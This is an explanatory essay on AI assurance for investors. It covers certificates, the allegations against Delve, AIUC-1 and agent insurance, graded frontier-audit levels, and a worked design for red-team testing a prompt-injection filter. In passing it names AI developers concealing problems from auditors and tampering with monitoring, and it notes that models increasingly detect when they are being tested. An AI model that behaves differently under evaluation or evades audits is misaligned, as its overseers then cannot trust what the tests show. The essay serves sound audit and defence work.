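ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, assessments of its systems' risks and effects, internal audits, and a process for correcting problems. An outside certification body checks that all this exists and that staff follow it. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour, so two certified companies could sell products with very different failure rates.

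Certificates and SOC 2 reports are still useful to an investor. A certified company should have risk assessments and incident records, which the investor can ask to read. A SOC 2 report names the auditor and describes each test, so an investor should request the full report rather than rely on the badge on the startup's website.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco startup, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* lists the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture firm General Catalyst among its other backers. The company reached a valuation of $300 million.

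In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company of fraud. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analysed draft reports from a spreadsheet that had leaked in December 2025. Of 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices for threats. Some drafts included the auditor's conclusions before clients had supplied descriptions of their own companies.

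The 259 Type II drafts had identical test results, including the same missing word. According to all 259, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

This is strong evidence that the results came from a template, but weaker evidence about the reports that auditors signed, because an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the draft. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply approved what Delve had written. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. Delve says it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also argued that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt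 the same standard controls.

Kaushik later apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he said the company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. These steps suggest Delve saw problems in its process, though Kaushik did not admit to fabricating anything. He blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data. Even if that is true, it has little bearing on whether the drafts are genuine.

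Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Insight Partners, which led the $32 million round, does not appear to have said publicly what it checked before investing. It could have asked for ten customers' final reports and compared the test results with ordinary software in an afternoon. No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the allegations.

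The price would have been another clue for an investor in one of Delve's customers. DeepDelver reports that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and added a second security certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

A startup that mainly wants a certificate has little reason to question a low audit price. DeepDelver's own company adopted Delve's ready-made security policies knowing they were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long. Customers wanted the report, and nobody was paying for a strict auditor. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* argues that oversight has not kept up with demand and that the AICPA needs to police the use of its logo. Investors can do some of the checking themselves by confirming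 the auditor's licence and calling the auditor to ask how it tested two or three controls.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

An insurer has a better reason to want accurate tests, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is building a business on this idea. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Nat Friedman's fund NFDG and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025).

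AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or issuing refunds. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover dangers that older certificates leave out, including prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* compares the standard with ISO 42001 and two other frameworks, and finds that only AIUC-1 combines a list of controls, test attacks on the product, independent certification and quarterly updates.

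To get insurance, a company goes through an audit against the AIUC-1 standard, and red-teamers attack its agent. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, describes the insurance as "tied to audit results". The voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained both a certificate and insurance for its agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. It isn't publicly clear how much a poor test result affects the premium, coverage limit or exclusions, so an investor should ask to see the policy and the test report behind it.

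The price of a policy can show how risky the insurer thinks a startup is. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover, it presumably thinks the chance of having to pay the full amount is below 2%. This inference fails if the insurer has excluded the most likely losses or set a low price to win customers in a new market.

AIUC also has mixed incentives, because it writes the standard and earns more when more companies buy certificates and policies. If other insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC may gain more from selling policies than from testing strictly. Zeltser thinks how much a certificate counts will depend on how the scheme is structured and governed and whether the market accepts it.

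### The limits of pricing rare harm

Insurers usually base their prices on past claims. If an AI agent causes a $200,000 loss once in 50 years of use, the average cost is $4,000 a year, and the insurer adds a margin for expenses and profit. With a few years of claims from many similar agents, the insurer could check whether $4,000 was about right.

Insurers learn much less about rare harm from insurance claims. To be 95% confident that an agent's annual chance of causing a disaster is below one in 1,000, an insurer would need about 3,000 years of combined experience without a disaster. With 300 customers, that would take ten years, and the models would have changed many times by then. The insurer would therefore have to rely on expert judgement, as an investor would.

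Many customers may also suffer the same failure at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim, expects ten claims a year. If the failures are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If every customer uses the same model and one fault triggers all the claims, it will receive 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the others. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agreed that dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour are real risks of AI.

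An insurer also has little financial reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit. On a $5 million policy, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 million or $5 billion, and Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Insurance cover for an AI agent is therefore some evidence that the agent rarely makes moderately expensive mistakes, but almost none that its underlying model is aligned.

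### Four assurance levels

An audit can examine a safety claim directly. In 2020, the report on verifiable claims by Miles Brundage and others recommended a task force to study how outsiders could audit AI systems and who would pay. It also proposed measuring computing power precisely enough for outsiders to check what a developer had used it for. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage led in 2026, turns these suggestions into a scheme for auditing whole companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that promote or perform such audits, and two work for AIUC, so they have an interest in the scheme's success.

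The scheme grades audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the auditor's access, time and independence can justify. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | One organisation, which discloses its conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
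| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing power and decisions; interviews across departments | Accredited auditors with several clients; waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; automatic monitoring | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the developer; a body that inspects their work | Several million dollars a year |
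| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything the auditor can't see. The auditor can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents, but can't detect deliberate concealment.

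At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that customers receive the model it examined. This can expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, but it can still miss a well-planned fraud or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

An auditor at level 3 may examine anything and watches major decisions as they happen. This access should reveal most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. The remaining danger is that someone has tampered with the monitoring.

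Level 4 is for situations where nobody trusts the developer, such as an agreement between rival countries to limit a dangerous kind of training. The auditors assume that the developer is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* rated the best practice in January 2026 as level 1 and listed METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. It projected that level 2 would become possible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. METR's access inside Anthropic since October resembles level 2 in some ways, but there is no public evidence that anyone has completed a level 2 audit.

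Higher levels cover more of the company because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the whole company. The audited product may be the developer's safest one. Staff may relax a filter after the test, or connect a harmless model to tools that make it dangerous. A company can also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

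*Frontier AI Auditing* expresses the hope that customers will push developers towards audits, but names Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as a company that doesn't prioritise selling to businesses, so this pressure may not reach it. Until SSI has customers, its investors are among the few outsiders who could demand an audit.

### Testing an invented startup's filter

The scheme is for developers of the most advanced models, but a seed investor can apply its principles. In an invented example, a startup with six employees is raising $4 million and advertises a filter that "stops 99% of attacks". The cheapest level 1 audit would cost 7.5% of the round, so the lead investor commissions a smaller test of this one claim.

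The startup and the investor first agree on a claim that a test could prove false. The claim is that version 2.3 of the filter, at the sensitivity customers use, blocks at least 99% of prompt injection attacks in English and no more than 1% of harmless requests. An attack counts only if it works when the filter is off, so that the startup doesn't get credit for blocking attacks the model would have resisted anyway.

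For the held-out test, the startup freezes version 2.3 of its filter, and the tester draws attacks from a private collection that the startup has never seen. The contract allows at most two versions of any idea, because 2,000 attacks made by rewording 20 ideas would be closer to a sample of 20. The startup runs the filter on a server that the tester controls, so it cannot keep the attacks and train on them.

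**The sample size.** Because 1% is a fairly high failure rate, the sample can be far smaller than the 300,000 summaries needed to confirm Pieces' advertised rate. About 300 attacks without a miss would be enough for 95% confidence. But a filter that really stops 99.5% would usually miss at least one attack in 300 and so fail the test. A larger sample with a few permitted misses is fairer:

| Attacks in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a filter stopping 99.5% passes |
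|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

In every row, a filter that stops exactly 99% of attacks has at most a 5% chance of passing. The investor chooses 2,000 attacks, with a limit of 12 errors, and tests for false alarms using 2,000 harmless requests and the same limit.

Two testers also spend 30 hours each trying to get past the filter, changing their attacks as they learn what it blocks. They report how many different ways past it they found and how long it took to find the first. This part has no pass mark because there is no accepted standard for how long a filter should withstand attack, but it shows a weakness that the percentage would hide.

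**The tester's independence.** The testing firm owns no shares in the startup or its competitors, and sells the startup no other services. The lead investor will own part of the startup and benefit from a good result, so it can't choose the firm alone. The investor and the startup name three qualified firms and draw one by lot. The chosen firm receives a fixed fee from the money raised, because *Frontier AI Auditing* says an auditor's pay must not depend on its findings.

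The tester publishes the number of attacks, misses and false alarms within 30 days, whatever the results. The startup may correct factual errors and remove the text of successful attacks until it has fixed the weakness. A published finding might read, "Version 2.3 missed 9 of 2,000 attacks. We did not test other languages or later versions." From those figures, a reader could be 95% confident that the filter stops at least 99.2% of attacks like the ones in the collection. The finding lapses when the startup changes the filter or its sensitivity.

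The investors pay $3.5 million at closing and the other $500,000 if the filter passes within 90 days. They can therefore sign quickly and test afterwards, which removes most of the risk of losing the deal to a faster fund. A filter that stops 99.5% of attacks has a 21% chance of failing a test by bad luck, so the startup may take one more test with new attacks, and the tester publishes both results. With the second test allowed, that filter has a 96% chance of earning the money, while one that stops exactly 99% has about an 8% chance.

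The work might take 200 hours: 120 for preparing and running the fixed test, 60 for the open-ended attack and 20 for the report. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost $40,000, or 1% of the round. Two people could finish in two and a half weeks, though the contract and the startup's corrections might extend that to five weeks. Such a test has no standard published price. The closest public figures are the $300,000 minimum for a level 1 audit and Delve's quotes of $6,000 to $15,000 for SOC 2, but neither covers the same work.

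### Objections to independent audits

Cost is a serious obstacle for small companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might abandon a product. A narrow test is much cheaper, and several investors and customers can use the same result. But a $40,000 test provides evidence about only one claim, so a startup with ten safety claims would have to choose which to test.

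Developers also worry that an auditor could leak a model's weights or reveal a weakness to attackers. Companies already manage similar risks during mergers, when a separate "clean team" reads confidential files and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or run tests inside a protected part of a chip that hides each side's data from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the chip method, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the invented startup, because the tester only needs to use the filter.

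The financial auditors of Enron and Wirecard failed to stop enormous frauds, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites both cases to show the danger of depending on a few large clients. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few leading developers. Insurers, a regulator or an industry levy could pay for the audits instead. The evidence for these alternatives is thin but encouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories' pollution auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

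There are also too few experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. If every developer requested a high-level audit, most would have to wait. Academics and security testers could do much of the narrower work, including the invented startup's test. But judging whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities requires rarer skills, and many people with those skills own shares in a developer or used to work for one.

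The hardest objection to answer is that the science is immature. Auditors have no agreed criteria for a safe model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Once a test becomes a condition of funding, companies will also tune their products to pass it. Testers can limit this for a filter by trying new attacks and adapting as they go, because everyone can see whether an attack worked. No comparable check exists for a claim that a model is aligned, so an auditor might follow every procedure correctly and still approve a dangerous system. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state their assurance level and assumptions in every report. That would help careful readers, but investors may still look only for a pass, as many companies do with SOC 2.
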